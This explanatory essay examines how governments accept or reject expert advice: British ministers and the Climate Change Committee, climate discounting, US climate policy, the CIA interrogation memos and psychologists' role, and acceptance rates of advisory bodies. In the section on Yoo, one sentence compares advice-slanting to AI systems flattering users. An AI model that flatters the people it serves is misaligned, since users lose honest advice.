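Ministers therefore accepted 23% of the recommendations at least in part. CAST's *When do policymakers accept and reject policy recommendations?* (2025), a briefing on the same research, mistakenly says that 2% of those were accepted in full. The table shows 12 full acceptances, which are 9% of the 134 acceptances and 2% of all 592 replies.

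Dudley took the five categories from an earlier study of parliamentary committees. A reply counted as full acceptance only if ministers explicitly agreed and promised to act. Agreeing with the general idea but not the details was partial acceptance, and promising to consider a recommendation was non-committal. Partial rejection covered replies that evaded the recommendation, often by claiming that existing policy already dealt with it. In 2019, for example, the committee asked for contingency plans in case developers delayed or cancelled low-carbon power stations. The government replied with a page about its existing schemes, including a construction milestone at a nuclear plant.

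Some of those claims about existing policy may have been true, so the 47% rejection rate probably overstates how often ministers opposed what the committee wanted. Acceptance did not guarantee results. In one of the five full acceptances on emissions, ministers promised to open the Green Deal, a loan scheme for improving buildings, to businesses by January 2013. Few people took out the loans, and the government stopped funding the scheme in 2015.

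Ministers have judged their own record far more favourably. In October 2023, according to edie's *Government rubbishes CCC’s recommendations on airport expansions and fossil fuels*, they claimed to be "partly or fully acting" on 85% of the committee's priority recommendations, mostly through commitments they had already made. Four months earlier, the committee had found credible plans for only a quarter of the emissions cuts the law required. The 85% covers a later year and only the priority recommendations, but most of the gap probably arises because ministers counted existing policy as agreement with the committee.

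### What made a recommendation easier to accept

Recommendations on emissions had more than four times the odds of acceptance if they covered several sectors of the economy rather than one. The odds of acceptance were 59% lower if a recommendation included a target, such as a number or a deadline, and about half as high if it concerned buildings. Officials told Dudley that broad recommendations were easier to accept because they constrained the government less. A recommendation to a department with no responsibility for climate policy had twice the odds of rejection.

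For recommendations on adaptation, only repetition predicted acceptance. The odds of acceptance were more than four times as high for recommendations the committee had made before as for new ones. Officials explained that three months was too short to assess a new idea, and that a later minister might be keener. The committee may also have repeated the proposals it thought had a chance, which would make repetition look more effective than it was. CAST advises climate advisers in general to repeat their recommendations, but repetition made no clear difference for those on emissions.

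These features accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in replies on emissions, and politics mattered more. Ministers accepted 43% of the recommendations on emissions during 2009 to 2011, a time one founding member of the committee called a "honeymoon period", but only 18% from 2012 to 2020. In 2019 they accepted one out of 48. By then the political consensus behind the Act had weakened, and the committee's advice had shifted from power stations to people's homes, where voters would notice the changes.

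The committee was fairly candid. One staff member said it kept making recommendations on diet and demand for flights because they were right, even though it knew ministers would ignore them. But staff also met officials beforehand and learned what the government might accept. Another interviewee said a senior civil servant might tell the chief executive, "Don't go too far, old boy." The acceptance rate might have been even lower if nobody had taken such hints.

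Written replies also do not record slower kinds of influence. Several interviewees believed years of advice on heating had changed how officials, companies and the public thought about heat pumps well before ministers adopted any policy. Others doubted that anyone could trace such a change to the committee, since many groups were saying the same thing.

### Why ministers accept targets and refuse policies

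By contrast, ministers have set all seven carbon budgets at or very close to the level the committee recommended. In 2011 they made the fourth subject to a review, which left it unchanged. The fifth looked slightly lower than the committee recommended only because the government left out international shipping. In 2019 Parliament also adopted the committee's recommendation to reach net zero by 2050, which means removing as much greenhouse gas from the air as the country still emits.

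The seventh carbon budget covers 2038 to 2042. On 2 June 2026, the energy secretary proposed to Parliament a cap of 535 million tonnes, about 87% below the 1990 level (Miliband, 2026). This was the committee's own figure (Climate Change Laws of the World, *The Seventh Carbon Budget*, 2026). MPs approved it on 24 June by 238 votes to 94 (CIBSE Journal, *MPs approve new target to cut carbon by 87% by 2042*).

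An official told Dudley that setting the overall target was "a lot easier than agreeing to specific policies". A minister who accepts a carbon budget for 2038 takes the credit at once and will almost certainly have left office before it starts, but one who accepts a rule about home heating has to defend it at the next election. Taizong similarly would reward a critic and carry on with the palace, though he had not put his promises into law.

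Britain did, however, meet the first three budgets, and by 2024 its emissions were about half their 1990 level. A recession and the pandemic helped, as did the closure of coal power stations, some of which would have shut anyway. Nobody can say how much of the fall the Act caused.

Some advice also succeeds late. In 2019, ministers accepted only one recommendation on emissions, and only in part. It was to bring international aviation and shipping formally into the Act's targets, which they said they were inclined to do later. MPs considered regulations to do so in the same debate as the seventh budget (Westminster Brief, 2026).

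The Act was still in force at that vote, but the main parties no longer all supported it. *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act* (Ward, 2025) criticises Conservative leader Kemi Badenoch's pledge to repeal the Act if her party wins a majority. Conservative and Reform UK MPs opposed the seventh budget (Holder, *'A decisive moment'*).

By the autumn ministers were talking mainly about bills. Carbon Brief's *UK budget 2026* (2026) reports that in October the chancellor, John Healey, announced a "new course on energy" to keep bills low. In November Paul wrote in *Cop out?* (2026) that the cost of living had displaced the environment in the minds of voters and many politicians. By then the committee had adjusted its own case to stress material benefits, much as Las Casas had told Charles V that justice would make him richer. In June it had recommended faster electrification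 as the best way to lower bills and make energy supplies more secure, according to Carbon Brief's *CCC* (2026).

### Discounting, and the value judgement inside it

Scientists can estimate how much damage a tonne of carbon dioxide will do in a hundred years. Deciding how much to spend now to prevent it also requires a view on how much that future damage matters. Economists express this as a discount rate, the percentage by which they shrink a loss for each year it lies ahead. The usual formula comes from the work of Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician, in 1928:

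*r* = *ρ* + *ηg*

- *r* is the discount rate.
- *ρ* (rho) is how much less people's wellbeing counts for each year it lies in the future, simply because it comes later.
- *η* (eta) is how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. If *η* is 1, a pound is worth half as much to someone with twice the income. If it is 2, a pound is worth a quarter as much.
- *g* is the yearly growth in consumption per person.

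Two economists made the choice of numbers famous. Nicholas Stern led a review for the British government in 2006 that called for large, immediate cuts in emissions. William Nordhaus of Yale, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on climate, preferred a modest carbon tax that would rise over time. A loss of £1 trillion in 100 years is worth £1 trillion ÷ (1 + *r*)¹⁰⁰ today, which gives very different results with their figures:

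| | *ρ* | *η* | *g* | *r* | Value today of £1 trillion lost in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | £249 billion |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | £4.7 billion |

On Stern's figures it would be worth paying 53 times as much to prevent the same loss.

Only *g* is purely a forecast, so better economic forecasting would narrow the disagreement but leave most of it. If both men knew that growth would be 2%, Stern's discount rate would rise to 2.1% and his figure would fall to £125 billion, still more than 26 times Nordhaus's. If they knew it would be 1.3%, Nordhaus's figure would rise to about £18 billion, and Stern's would still be nearly 14 times as large.

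The choice of *ρ* is a moral one. Ramsey called it "ethically indefensible" to count later enjoyments for less than earlier ones. Stern agreed, and set *ρ* above zero only to allow for the chance that humanity dies out. The choice of *η* is partly moral, because it also expresses how much a gain to a poor person should count compared with a gain to a rich one. If future people will be richer than we are, a high *η* makes their losses count for less.

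Nordhaus objected that a government should not impose a philosopher's discount rate on the public. He chose figures to match the returns people demand on their investments. If other projects earn 5.5%, he argued, putting the money into climate policy that earns 1.4% leaves future people poorer than they could have been. Partha Dasgupta, another Cambridge economist, showed that in a simple model Stern's values of *ρ* and *η* would require people to save 97.5% of their income for their descendants, which hardly anyone thinks is a duty. Stern's defenders answer that market returns reflect the preferences of people alive today, and that those who will bear the damage cannot take part in the market. Nordhaus's method is therefore also a moral choice, because it lets the present generation decide how much later ones count.

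Surveyed experts agree to some extent on the discount rate, but less on the reasons for it. In 2001 Martin Weitzman published the answers of more than 2,000 economists, whose average rate was about 4%. Moritz Drupp and colleagues reported a survey of about 200 specialists in a 2018 paper. The specialists' median rate was 2%, which would make the £1 trillion loss worth £138 billion today, and more than three-quarters of them found that rate acceptable. Their most common answer for *ρ* was zero, though the average was 1.1%. Philosophers in a later survey also gave a median rate of 2%, but for different reasons. A minister who wants a defensible number can use these results, but they do not show that the number is right, just as the Brock Committee's unanimity did not justify sterilisation.

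### American presidents and the science since 2001

In 2001 President George W. Bush asked the National Academy of Sciences to check the evidence on warming. Within a month it reported that greenhouse gases from human activity were raising temperatures. On 11 June Bush accepted the finding in a speech but kept to his earlier decision not to join the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty that required rich countries to cut their emissions. He objected that it would put Americans out of work and that it exempted China and India. The second objection had some force because their emissions were growing fast, but Bush did not replace the treaty with binding cuts of his own.

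Later presidents could change climate policy less conspicuously by adjusting the discount rate. American agencies used a "social cost of carbon", the estimated harm in dollars from one more ton of carbon dioxide, to judge whether a regulation was worth its cost. Under Barack Obama the main figure was about $50, at a discount rate of 3%. In Donald Trump's first term it fell to between $1 and $7, because officials added a 7% rate and counted only harm inside the United States. Under Joe Biden the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) raised it to $190, using a 2% rate and newer estimates of damage. In 2025 Trump's government told agencies to stop using the figure unless a law required it. Much of the change in the figure came from decisions about whose losses to count and how much weight to give them.

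Trump also changed who gave the advice. In 2025 his government dismissed the experts writing the next national climate assessment, and his energy secretary chose five scientists known for doubting mainstream conclusions to write a separate review. They reported in July that warming seemed to do less economic damage than commonly believed. In September the National Academies answered that the evidence of harm from greenhouse gases was beyond scientific dispute. In January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the 1992 climate convention and from the IPCC.

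The following month the EPA repealed its 2009 "endangerment finding", which had concluded that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare and was the legal basis for limiting emissions from cars. The agency argued mainly that Congress had never given it the power to set such limits. Opponents challenged the repeal in court, but the Academies' defence of the science did not help them much there because the agency's main argument was about the law.

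## Lawyers and psychologists who approved harsh interrogation, 2002–2009

The Environmental Protection Agency relied mainly on lawyers when it repealed its climate finding. Unlike scientists, lawyers can give officials protection from punishment. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) wanted that protection before it used waterboarding and other harsh methods on prisoners. Justice Department lawyers provided it, relying partly on assurances from psychologists.

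American law made torture a crime. The United States had also ratified the Convention Against Torture, which allows no exception for war or emergency, and President George W. Bush had ordered the armed forces to treat prisoners humanely. Those commitments are the standard here for judging the advice.

### How a legal opinion protects an official

The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), a small office in the Justice Department, interprets the law for the president and federal agencies. Its opinions bind the whole executive branch. Many stay secret and never reach a court, so no opposing lawyer can find any mistakes in them.

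The Justice Department also decides whom to prosecute under federal law, and it would struggle to convict an official for doing what it had told him was legal. Jack Goldsmith, who ran the department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) in 2003 and 2004, called this the power to hand out "get-out-of-jail-free cards". The department's internal ethics office, the Office of Professional Responsibility, quotes him in its *Investigation into the Office of Legal Counsel's Memoranda* (2009), the fullest account of how OLC approved the CIA's methods.

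### The Geneva dispute

In January 2002 officials disagreed over whether the Geneva Conventions, the treaties on the treatment of people captured in war, applied to the new conflict. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) concluded that members of al-Qaeda did not qualify even for Common Article 3, a minimum standard that forbids cruel and degrading treatment, because the article covered only civil wars. Philip Zelikow later explained to the Senate that the article's drafters had mentioned civil wars because they thought the rest of the Conventions already protected people in international wars (*Statement of Philip Zelikow*, 2009).

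Federal law at the time made any breach of Common Article 3 a war crime. Alberto Gonzales, the White House counsel, listed a lower risk of prosecution among the advantages of OLC's position. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, objected in writing that setting the Conventions aside would reverse more than a century of American policy, endanger captured American soldiers and alienate allies. His department's legal adviser, William Taft, objected too. On 7 February Bush accepted that the Conventions covered the war with the Taliban, as Powell wanted, but sided with OLC on al-Qaeda and on Common Article 3. His order to treat prisoners humanely applied to the armed forces and did not mention the CIA.

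### The psychologists' plan and the CIA's request

In March 2002 American and Pakistani forces captured Abu Zubaydah. The CIA described him as one of al-Qaeda's most senior leaders, a claim the government later dropped. Two FBI interrogators won enough of his trust that he identified Khalid Sheikh Mohammed as the planner of the September 11 attacks. The CIA believed he was still withholding information and took over the interrogation.

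The CIA's new methods came from two psychologists it had hired as contractors, James Mitchell and Bruce Jessen. They had worked in a military programme that prepares American personnel for capture by subjecting them to mild versions of the abuse they might face. Neither had interrogated a real prisoner. The two proposed twelve techniques, including slaps, confinement in a small box, up to eleven days without sleep, waterboarding and a mock burial. In waterboarding, an interrogator pours water over a cloth on the prisoner's face to make him feel that he is drowning.

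The aim was to produce "learned helplessness", a passive state in which a prisoner believes that resistance is futile. The training programme's own manual told instructors to prevent this state in their students and to back off when a student became too frustrated to resist.

CIA officers worried that they could go to prison, so the agency's lawyers asked the Justice Department to promise in advance not to prosecute. Michael Chertoff, who ran the department's criminal division, refused at a meeting on 13 July. The FBI's representative said the bureau would take no part in such interrogations even if they were legal. The opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) was the remaining way to get protection.

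Attorney General John Ashcroft initially limited knowledge of the work to himself and five colleagues. Nobody told the State Department, whose lawyers had objected in the Geneva dispute. John Bellinger, the National Security Council's lawyer, told the Office of Professional Responsibility that the CIA had insisted on this, but the CIA's lawyer said he had left the choice to the White House.

The question was also narrow, because the CIA asked only whether its plan would break the law against torture, not whether the plan was cruel, wise or likely to work. The question put to the physicists of 1945 also left out the main decision, but they at least discussed alternatives.

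### The memos of 1 August 2002

John Yoo, a deputy at OLC, drafted two memos with a junior colleague, and the head of the office, Jay Bybee, signed both. The unclassified one interpreted the law, which defines torture as an act "specifically intended to inflict severe physical or mental pain or suffering". Yoo and Bybee narrowed this definition in several steps:

- Physical pain counted as severe only if it was as intense as the pain of a serious injury, "such as death or organ failure". They took this idea from laws on health benefits, which mention severe pain as a sign of a medical emergency.
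- Mental suffering counted only if it caused lasting psychological harm.
- An interrogator who believed in good faith that he would not cause such harm lacked the intent that the crime required.
- Even if he did torture someone, the law might be unconstitutional when applied to interrogations the president had ordered in wartime, and the interrogator might be able to plead necessity or self-defence.

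The memo's sections on defences and the president's powers were late additions. On 15 July Yoo told his colleague to add a footnote saying that the memo would not discuss either subject. They met Gonzales at the White House the next day and began writing about both subjects on 17 July. Patrick Philbin, the deputy who reviewed the draft, thought the new sections unnecessary. He remembered Yoo answering, "They want it in there." Yoo told the Office of Professional Responsibility that OLC's own lawyers had felt something was missing. The investigators thought it more likely that someone at the White House meeting had asked for the sections, perhaps because Chertoff had refused to promise immunity.

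In the classified memo, OLC approved ten techniques, including waterboarding. The CIA had dropped the mock burial after OLC warned that it would delay approval. Yoo and Bybee relied on the CIA's account of its psychologists' research to assess mental harm. A CIA office had cautioned OLC that it could not promise that a prisoner would come through as safely as a volunteer, especially if he believed the treatment would continue for the rest of his life. Yoo and Bybee still called lasting harm "highly improbable". The CIA then treated the legal advice as permission, although it had supplied the facts on which that advice depended.

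The CIA waterboarded Abu Zubaydah at least 83 times in August 2002. Trainees in the military programme that taught resistance to interrogation were usually waterboarded once, and never more than twice.

Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, had said she would not object if the attorney general found the techniques legal. According to CIA records, her staff decided not to brief Bush, although he later wrote that he had approved the list himself. The lawyers thought policymakers should decide whether to use the techniques, so each group could leave the moral decision to the other.

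### Mora's objections at the Pentagon

Alberto Mora, the navy's general counsel, had no responsibility for interrogations. In *Statement for the Record* (Mora, 2004), he recounts how navy investigators brought him reports in December 2002 that interrogators at Guantánamo Bay were abusing prisoners. He then discovered that Donald Rumsfeld, the secretary of defense, had approved stress positions, hooding and the use of prisoners' phobias, such as fear of dogs. Rumsfeld had written on the approval memo that he stood for eight to ten hours a day, and asked why prisoners' standing was limited to four.

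Mora assumed that busy officials had made a mistake. He explained the problem to William Haynes, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, went on holiday, and returned to find nothing had changed. When he raised it with Haynes again on 9 January, he admitted that if a prisoner knew of an imminent nuclear attack on a city, he would probably torture the man himself and accept the consequences, but he did not think the government should change its laws to permit torture. He also warned that the country could lose its allies and Rumsfeld could lose his job because of the policy.

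On 15 January Mora delivered his objections in an unsigned memo and said he would sign it that afternoon unless the techniques stopped. Rumsfeld suspended them the same day. Haynes had already hinted that changes were coming, so the threat may only have hastened them.

Rumsfeld then appointed a working group to recommend new rules, and OLC sent it a draft opinion by Yoo that repeated much of the August memo. Mora thought the draft was badly wrong, but OLC's opinions were binding, and the group's leaders rejected contributions that conflicted with the draft. When Mora asked Yoo whether the president could order torture, Yoo said yes and added that Mora's objection concerned policy, not law. Mora asked where he could discuss the policy, and Yoo said he didn't know, but suggested it might be there in the Pentagon.

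Mora partly succeeded. The 24 techniques that Rumsfeld approved in April 2003 excluded stress positions, hooding and the use of phobias. But the Pentagon never sent Mora the group's final report, and he came to assume that nobody had finished it.

### New reasoning, same permission

Goldsmith, whom Bush had appointed to replace Bybee, thought Yoo's opinion for the Pentagon was "deeply flawed", and in December 2003 he told Haynes to stop relying on it. In June 2004 a newspaper published the unclassified August memo, and Goldsmith decided to withdraw that too. He told Ashcroft of his decision and submitted his resignation the next day.

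His successor, Daniel Levin, recalled that his first reaction to the August memo was "this is insane, who wrote this?" Levin had CIA interrogators waterboard him so that he would know what he was judging. On 30 December 2004 he published a replacement that dropped the comparison with organ failure and the sections on presidential power and defences. He also showed State Department lawyers a draft of his classified opinion, and told the Office of Professional Responsibility that they sent back two rounds of excellent comments, the kind of criticism OLC could have had in 2002.

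None of this stopped the CIA for long. Goldsmith had let it keep nine of the ten techniques. In August 2004 Levin approved waterboarding for one prisoner, though he called its legality "a close and difficult question", and the CIA never waterboarded that prisoner. Levin's published opinion noted that its new reasoning did not change OLC's earlier conclusions about the treatment of prisoners. In May 2005 Levin's successor, Steven Bradbury, found the techniques lawful singly and in combination. Later that month he also concluded that they were not cruel, inhuman or degrading.

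### Zelikow's dissent and the end of the programme

In December 2005 Congress banned cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment of prisoners anywhere in the world, but under Bradbury's opinion the ban might have changed nothing. Philip Zelikow, a senior adviser to Secretary of State Rice, challenged Bradbury's reasoning in a State Department memo of 15 February 2006, *The McCain Amendment and U.S. Obligations under Article 16*. Zelikow argued that the courts were unlikely to accept waterboarding, stress positions or confinement in boxes, though they might accept slaps. In his testimony, he pointed out that if OLC was right, the Constitution would in principle allow the same treatment of American citizens at home.

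Zelikow then heard that officials wanted to collect and destroy every copy. He ignored the request. In KPBS's *Was Critical Note Muzzled By Bush White House* (2009), he guessed that the White House thought he was "out of line" because his job did not entitle him to give legal opinions. A copy survived in the State Department's files, and the National Security Archive (2012), a research group that had requested it, published it six years later.

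The Supreme Court had more effect. In June 2006 it ruled that Common Article 3 did protect these prisoners, which exposed interrogators to possible prosecution for war crimes. In September Bush announced that he was moving the CIA's prisoners to Guantánamo. Rice had urged this for months, so her advice had given Bush an option to adopt once the legal danger was real. But he also got Congress to narrow the war crimes law, and in 2007 he authorised the CIA to resume some harsh techniques, supported by another opinion from Bradbury. On 22 January 2009, two days after taking office, Barack Obama forbade officials to rely on any of the Justice Department's interrogation advice from the Bush years.

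### Did the techniques work?

In December 2014, the Senate intelligence committee published a summary of its long study of CIA records. The committee found that the techniques were not an effective way to get intelligence. Of the 39 prisoners who underwent them, seven produced no intelligence while in CIA custody. The committee examined the 20 successes the CIA cited most often and concluded that the techniques had either played no part in them or had not produced the unique information the CIA claimed. It also found that the agency had repeatedly given the Justice Department inaccurate information.

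In its reply, the CIA admitted serious failings in how it ran the programme, but said these prisoners had provided information that helped to prevent attacks and catch terrorists. It said no one could know whether it could have learned the same things by other means. Republican senators and former CIA directors objected that the committee's staff had not interviewed the people involved.

Zelikow agreed that the programme had produced a good deal of useful intelligence, as any competent questioning of such prisoners would, but he argued that its value should be compared with that of the alternatives. The CIA had told the government's leaders that no good alternative existed, but in its later reply it effectively admitted that it could not prove this. Abu Zubaydah had identified Khalid Sheikh Mohammed under ordinary questioning, and Michael Gelles, the navy investigators' chief psychologist,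 told Mora that most specialists considered coercion ineffective. In testimony reported by Democracy Now!, Ali Soufan, one of the FBI interrogators, called the techniques "slow, ineffective, unreliable and harmful".

### The American Psychological Association

When Levin approved waterboarding, he required a doctor and a psychologist to attend every session, so the programme needed professionals who were willing to take part. In 2005 an American Psychological Association (APA) task force decided that psychologists could ethically assist in interrogations. Most of its voting members worked for the military or intelligence agencies.

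Critics complained for years, and in November 2014 the APA hired a lawyer, David Hoffman, to investigate. His team produced the 542-page *Independent Review Relating to APA Ethics Guidelines, National Security Interrogations, and Torture* (Hoffman, Carter and colleagues, 2015). According to Sutton's *Torture report 'will help define the meaning of psychology'* (2015), the review found that APA officials had colluded with the Defense Department to keep the ethical guidelines loose and had mishandled complaints against prominent military psychologists. Physicians for Human Rights' *Preliminary Statement on the Hoffman Report* adds that the APA also colluded with the CIA, to a lesser extent. Social Science Space (2015) reported that a member of the APA committee overseeing the review called the findings "deeply disturbing".

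Military psychologists disputed the report's accuracy and completeness in the Society for Military Psychology's *Hoffman Independent Review*. They also objected to the APA's decision to respond by barring psychologists from national security interrogations. But even if there was no collusion, a panel drawn largely from the agencies that wanted psychologists' help was a poor choice to decide whether psychologists should provide it.

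### Misconduct or poor judgement

Yoo argued that his job was to state the law, leaving moral and political objections to others. The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule agreed. But Yoo's critics also said he had got the law wrong. The legal ethicist David Luban told the Senate that a lawyer advising a client must "tell it straight", and called the memos "an ethical train wreck" (Luban, 2009, *Testimony of David Luban*). Bush's last attorney general, Michael Mukasey, thought the unclassified memo was a "slovenly mistake" but said allowance should be made for the fear and haste that followed the attacks. Haste is a weak excuse, since Yoo told investigators that he had felt little time pressure until near the end.

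In July 2009 the Office of Professional Responsibility concluded that Yoo had committed intentional misconduct and that Bybee had acted recklessly. David Margolis, a senior Justice Department official, reduced these findings to poor judgement the following January because the investigators had not identified a clear rule that the two men broke (Margolis 2010, *Memorandum of Decision Regarding the Objections to the Findings of Professional Misconduct*). He agreed, however, that they had overstated their certainty and neglected opposing arguments.

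Margolis called it "a close question" whether Yoo had slanted his advice on purpose. A former colleague testified that Yoo had long believed in sweeping presidential power and would have refused to write the opposite. If so, he gave a sincere opinion that happened to be the one the CIA needed, rather than flattering his client as people fear AI systems will flatter users. The officials in charge kept out most of the people who would have disagreed.

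In April 2009 Obama's government upheld the legal protection the memos had given, promising not to prosecute CIA officers who had relied on them in good faith. The Justice Department investigated some officers who might have gone beyond what the memos allowed, including in two cases where prisoners had died, but closed the last of those inquiries in 2012 without charging anyone.

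## How often official advice is accepted, and what changes politicians' minds

The interrogation memos became famous because they led to abuse and then to years of investigation, but most official advice attracts no such attention. Researchers can avoid studying only the famous disputes by counting everything an advisory body recommended and checking what the government did about each item. They have done this for public health, medicines and national security, and reported acceptance rates from about 10% to nearly 90%.

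### Acceptance rates

In March 2020 the Swiss government gave a scientific task force a formal mandate to advise it on COVID-19. Eichenberger, Varone and colleagues (2023), in *When do decision makers listen (less) to experts*, collected the recommendations the task force published up to June 2021. They kept 186, after removing repeats and advice that endorsed decisions the government had already taken. They then looked for matches among 739 measures the government had announced in press releases. The government had carried out 66 recommendations in full and 39 in part, and had not acted on the other 81.

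The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a new drug, can ask a committee of outside experts to vote on the question in public, but it does not have to follow the vote. In *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023) compared 298 votes from 2010 to 2021 with the agency's eventual decisions and found that it had followed 262 of them.

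In a 1975 book, the political scientist Thomas Wolanin traced what happened to 99 American presidential commissions. Tama, in *Terrorism and National Security Reform*, reports that Wolanin found roughly half had an important recommendation acted on. Moore (1985), in *Breaking the Entitlements Deadlock with a Presidential Commission*, cites the same book but reports that over two-thirds had at least one principal recommendation adopted. The two figures may measure different things.

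Tama studied 51 national security commissions that reported between 1981 and 2006, checking whether the government had wholly or partly adopted their main proposals within two years. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Learning from the Cyberspace Solarium Commission* summarises his results. It reports that the most successful commissions, those set up by the executive branch after a crisis, had about half of their recommendations implemented, while commissions not prompted by a crisis had about 31% fully adopted. The two figures may rest on different measures.

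Amy Zegart, who studies intelligence agencies, got a much bleaker result when she tracked 340 proposals for reforming American intelligence from a dozen unclassified studies between 1991 and 2001 (Zegart 2007). Officials did nothing about 268 of them and fully implemented 35, most of which were suggestions to study the problem further.

Advisory bodies also track what happens to their own recommendations. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created to advise on defence against cyberattacks, reported on its 82 recommendations in 2022 (Executive Gov, 2022). Former members of the commission on the 11 September 2001 attacks did the same in 2011 (The Washington Times, 2011). The table also includes the Australian royal commission that reported in 1991 on the deaths of Aboriginal people in custody, and the Law Commission, which recommends reforms to the law of England and Wales.

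| Advisory body | Sample and period | What counted as acceptance | Rate | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss COVID-19 task force | 186 recommendations, 2020–21 | Government announced a matching measure | 35.5% fully, 21% partly | Eichenberger and colleagues |
| FDA drug committees | 298 votes, 2010–21 | FDA's action matched the majority vote | 88% | Daval and colleagues |
| US presidential commissions | 99 commissions, 1948–73 | Government acted on at least one important recommendation | Roughly half, or over two-thirds | Wolanin, as others report him |
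| US national security commissions | 51 commissions, 1981–2006 | Government adopted main proposals within two years | About half after a crisis, about 31% otherwise | Tama |
| Studies of US intelligence | 340 recommendations, 1991–2001 | Agencies implemented the proposal before the 2001 attacks | 10% fully | Zegart |
| Cyberspace Solarium Commission | 82 recommendations, to 2022 | Full implementation | 30.5% | The commission |
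| 9/11 Commission | 41 recommendations, 2004–11 | Implementation "to some degree" | 78% | Its former members |
| Australian royal commission on deaths in custody | 339 recommendations, 1991–2018 | Governments took the recommended action | 64% fully, 30% mostly or partly | Deloitte, for the Australian government |
| Law Commission | Its law reform reports since 1965 | Parliament or government implemented the report, wholly or partly | About two-thirds | The commission |

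### Why nobody can rank these bodies

The rates in the table measure different things because some researchers counted commissions and others counted recommendations. For example, a presidential commission on weapons intelligence made 74 proposals in 2005. If the government had adopted one important proposal and ignored the rest, Wolanin's method would have counted the commission as a success, while Zegart's would have given a rate of just over 1%.

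Tama and Zegart also disagree about when a recommendation has succeeded. Tama counted it as a success once a president or Congress adopted the reform, because most commissions have disbanded by the time officials carry it out. Zegart required implementation. In Holsti, Dahl and colleagues (2012), *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16*, a set of reviews of Tama's book, the political scientist Glenn Hastedt gives an example of the gap between adoption and implementation. The 9/11 Commission's recommendations led to a board to protect privacy and civil liberties, but he writes that it had been virtually invisible under two presidents.

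The results also depend on when the researcher stops counting. A year after the votes on new drugs, the FDA looked stricter than its advisers, because it had yet to approve 22 drugs they supported and had approved only eight they opposed. By November 2022 it looked more lenient, because only five of the drugs they supported remained unapproved and it had approved 20 they opposed. (The later figures leave out eight votes that a second vote had replaced.) Many of the approvals after a negative vote came years later, when new evidence may have emerged, so the agency was not necessarily overruling its experts in every case.

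In January 2001 a commission led by the former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman warned that a direct attack on American soil was likely within 25 years. The new government largely ignored its proposal for a homeland security agency. After the attacks that September, a senator took up the proposal, and it became the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002. A count of accepted advice made in August 2001 would therefore have recorded the commission as a failure.

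High acceptance rates can also be less impressive than they look. The FDA eventually approved 162 of the 207 new drugs in the main comparison, so a committee that always voted yes would have matched 78% of the FDA's decisions, compared with 88% for the real committees. The real votes did help predict the FDA's decisions, since it approved 97% of the drugs that advisers supported and only a third of those they opposed. But most of the agreement came from drugs that the advisers supported and the FDA approved.

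The studies also treat repeated advice differently. Eichenberger and colleagues removed repeats, while the researchers who found that British ministers accepted 23% of the Climate Change Committee's recommendations included repeats in their count.

Who counts the implemented recommendations matters as much as the number reported. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission reported that 30.5% of its recommendations had been fully implemented, another 28% were nearing implementation and almost 27% were on track. A sympathetic account could add these together and report about 85%. In Australia, the government hired the consultancy Deloitte to review what it and the states had done about deaths in custody. Indigenous Australians had continued to die in custody throughout the period. A group of academics objected that Deloitte had relied heavily on governments' own descriptions of their actions and had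 not examined whether those actions achieved anything.

Ratings by insiders do not solve this problem. Tama also asked commission members, their staff and other officials to rate each commission's effect on policy from one to five, and the median score was 2.95. Between two and twenty people rated each commission. Loch Johnson, who had worked for a commission that scored 2.78, complained in reviewing Tama's book that another had scored 3.08 even though the government had adopted none of its main recommendations after a year and a half.

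### Acceptance without influence

Even a perfect count of accepted recommendations would not show that the advice changed anything. Eichenberger and colleagues recorded a match whenever the Swiss government announced something the task force had recommended, but the government might have limited gatherings anyway as hospitals filled. They could exclude measures that ministers had already announced, but had no way to exclude those already decided on in private.

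Daval and colleagues give three possible reasons why the FDA so often agrees with its advisers. The advisers may persuade the agency, they may correctly predict what it was going to do, or the agency may organise the committee to favour the decision it wants. Only persuasion would mean that the advice changed the agency's decision.

There is good evidence that governments shape the advice they receive before the experts start work. *Political and administrative control of expert groups* (Hesstvedt and Christensen, 2021) draws on interviews with 26 Norwegian civil servants and academics and an analysis of more than 400 advisory commissions active between 1990 and 2017. Politicians very rarely interfered once a commission had started work, because outside academics could have exposed them. Instead, they narrowed its terms of reference and chose some experts for partisan reasons. Civil servants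 did this too, and also joined the commissions or their secretariats. Control was tightest over commissions that the finance ministry appointed.

Moore recommended the same technique openly. He advised President Reagan to appoint a commission on welfare and pension spending, pick members willing to challenge existing programmes, keep out "zealots", and forbid any discussion of tax increases because the government had already rejected them. His model was the Scowcroft Commission of 1983, which found a compromise that persuaded Congress to pay for the MX nuclear missile. That commission changed votes in Congress but did not change Reagan's goal, since he had wanted the missile all along.

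The Law Commission's two-thirds rate also reflects how its projects are chosen. Under a 2010 agreement, the commission takes on a project only after a minister has confirmed a serious intention to reform that area of law. Ministers can therefore turn away unwelcome advice before anyone has written it, and these refusals don't lower the rate.

A government can also stop asking for advice. The FDA held 50 committee meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. It agreed with its committees at a roughly steady rate, but on fewer decisions. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of research on the agency, takes the decline as a sign that the FDA is strategic about when it seeks outside advice. BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* reports figures from the investment bank Jefferies showing that the FDA held seven meetings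 in 2025 and went against three of the votes. Seven meetings are too few to show a trend. Jefferies also reported that the agency had decided to phase out meetings on individual drugs, which would leave few votes to compare with its decisions.

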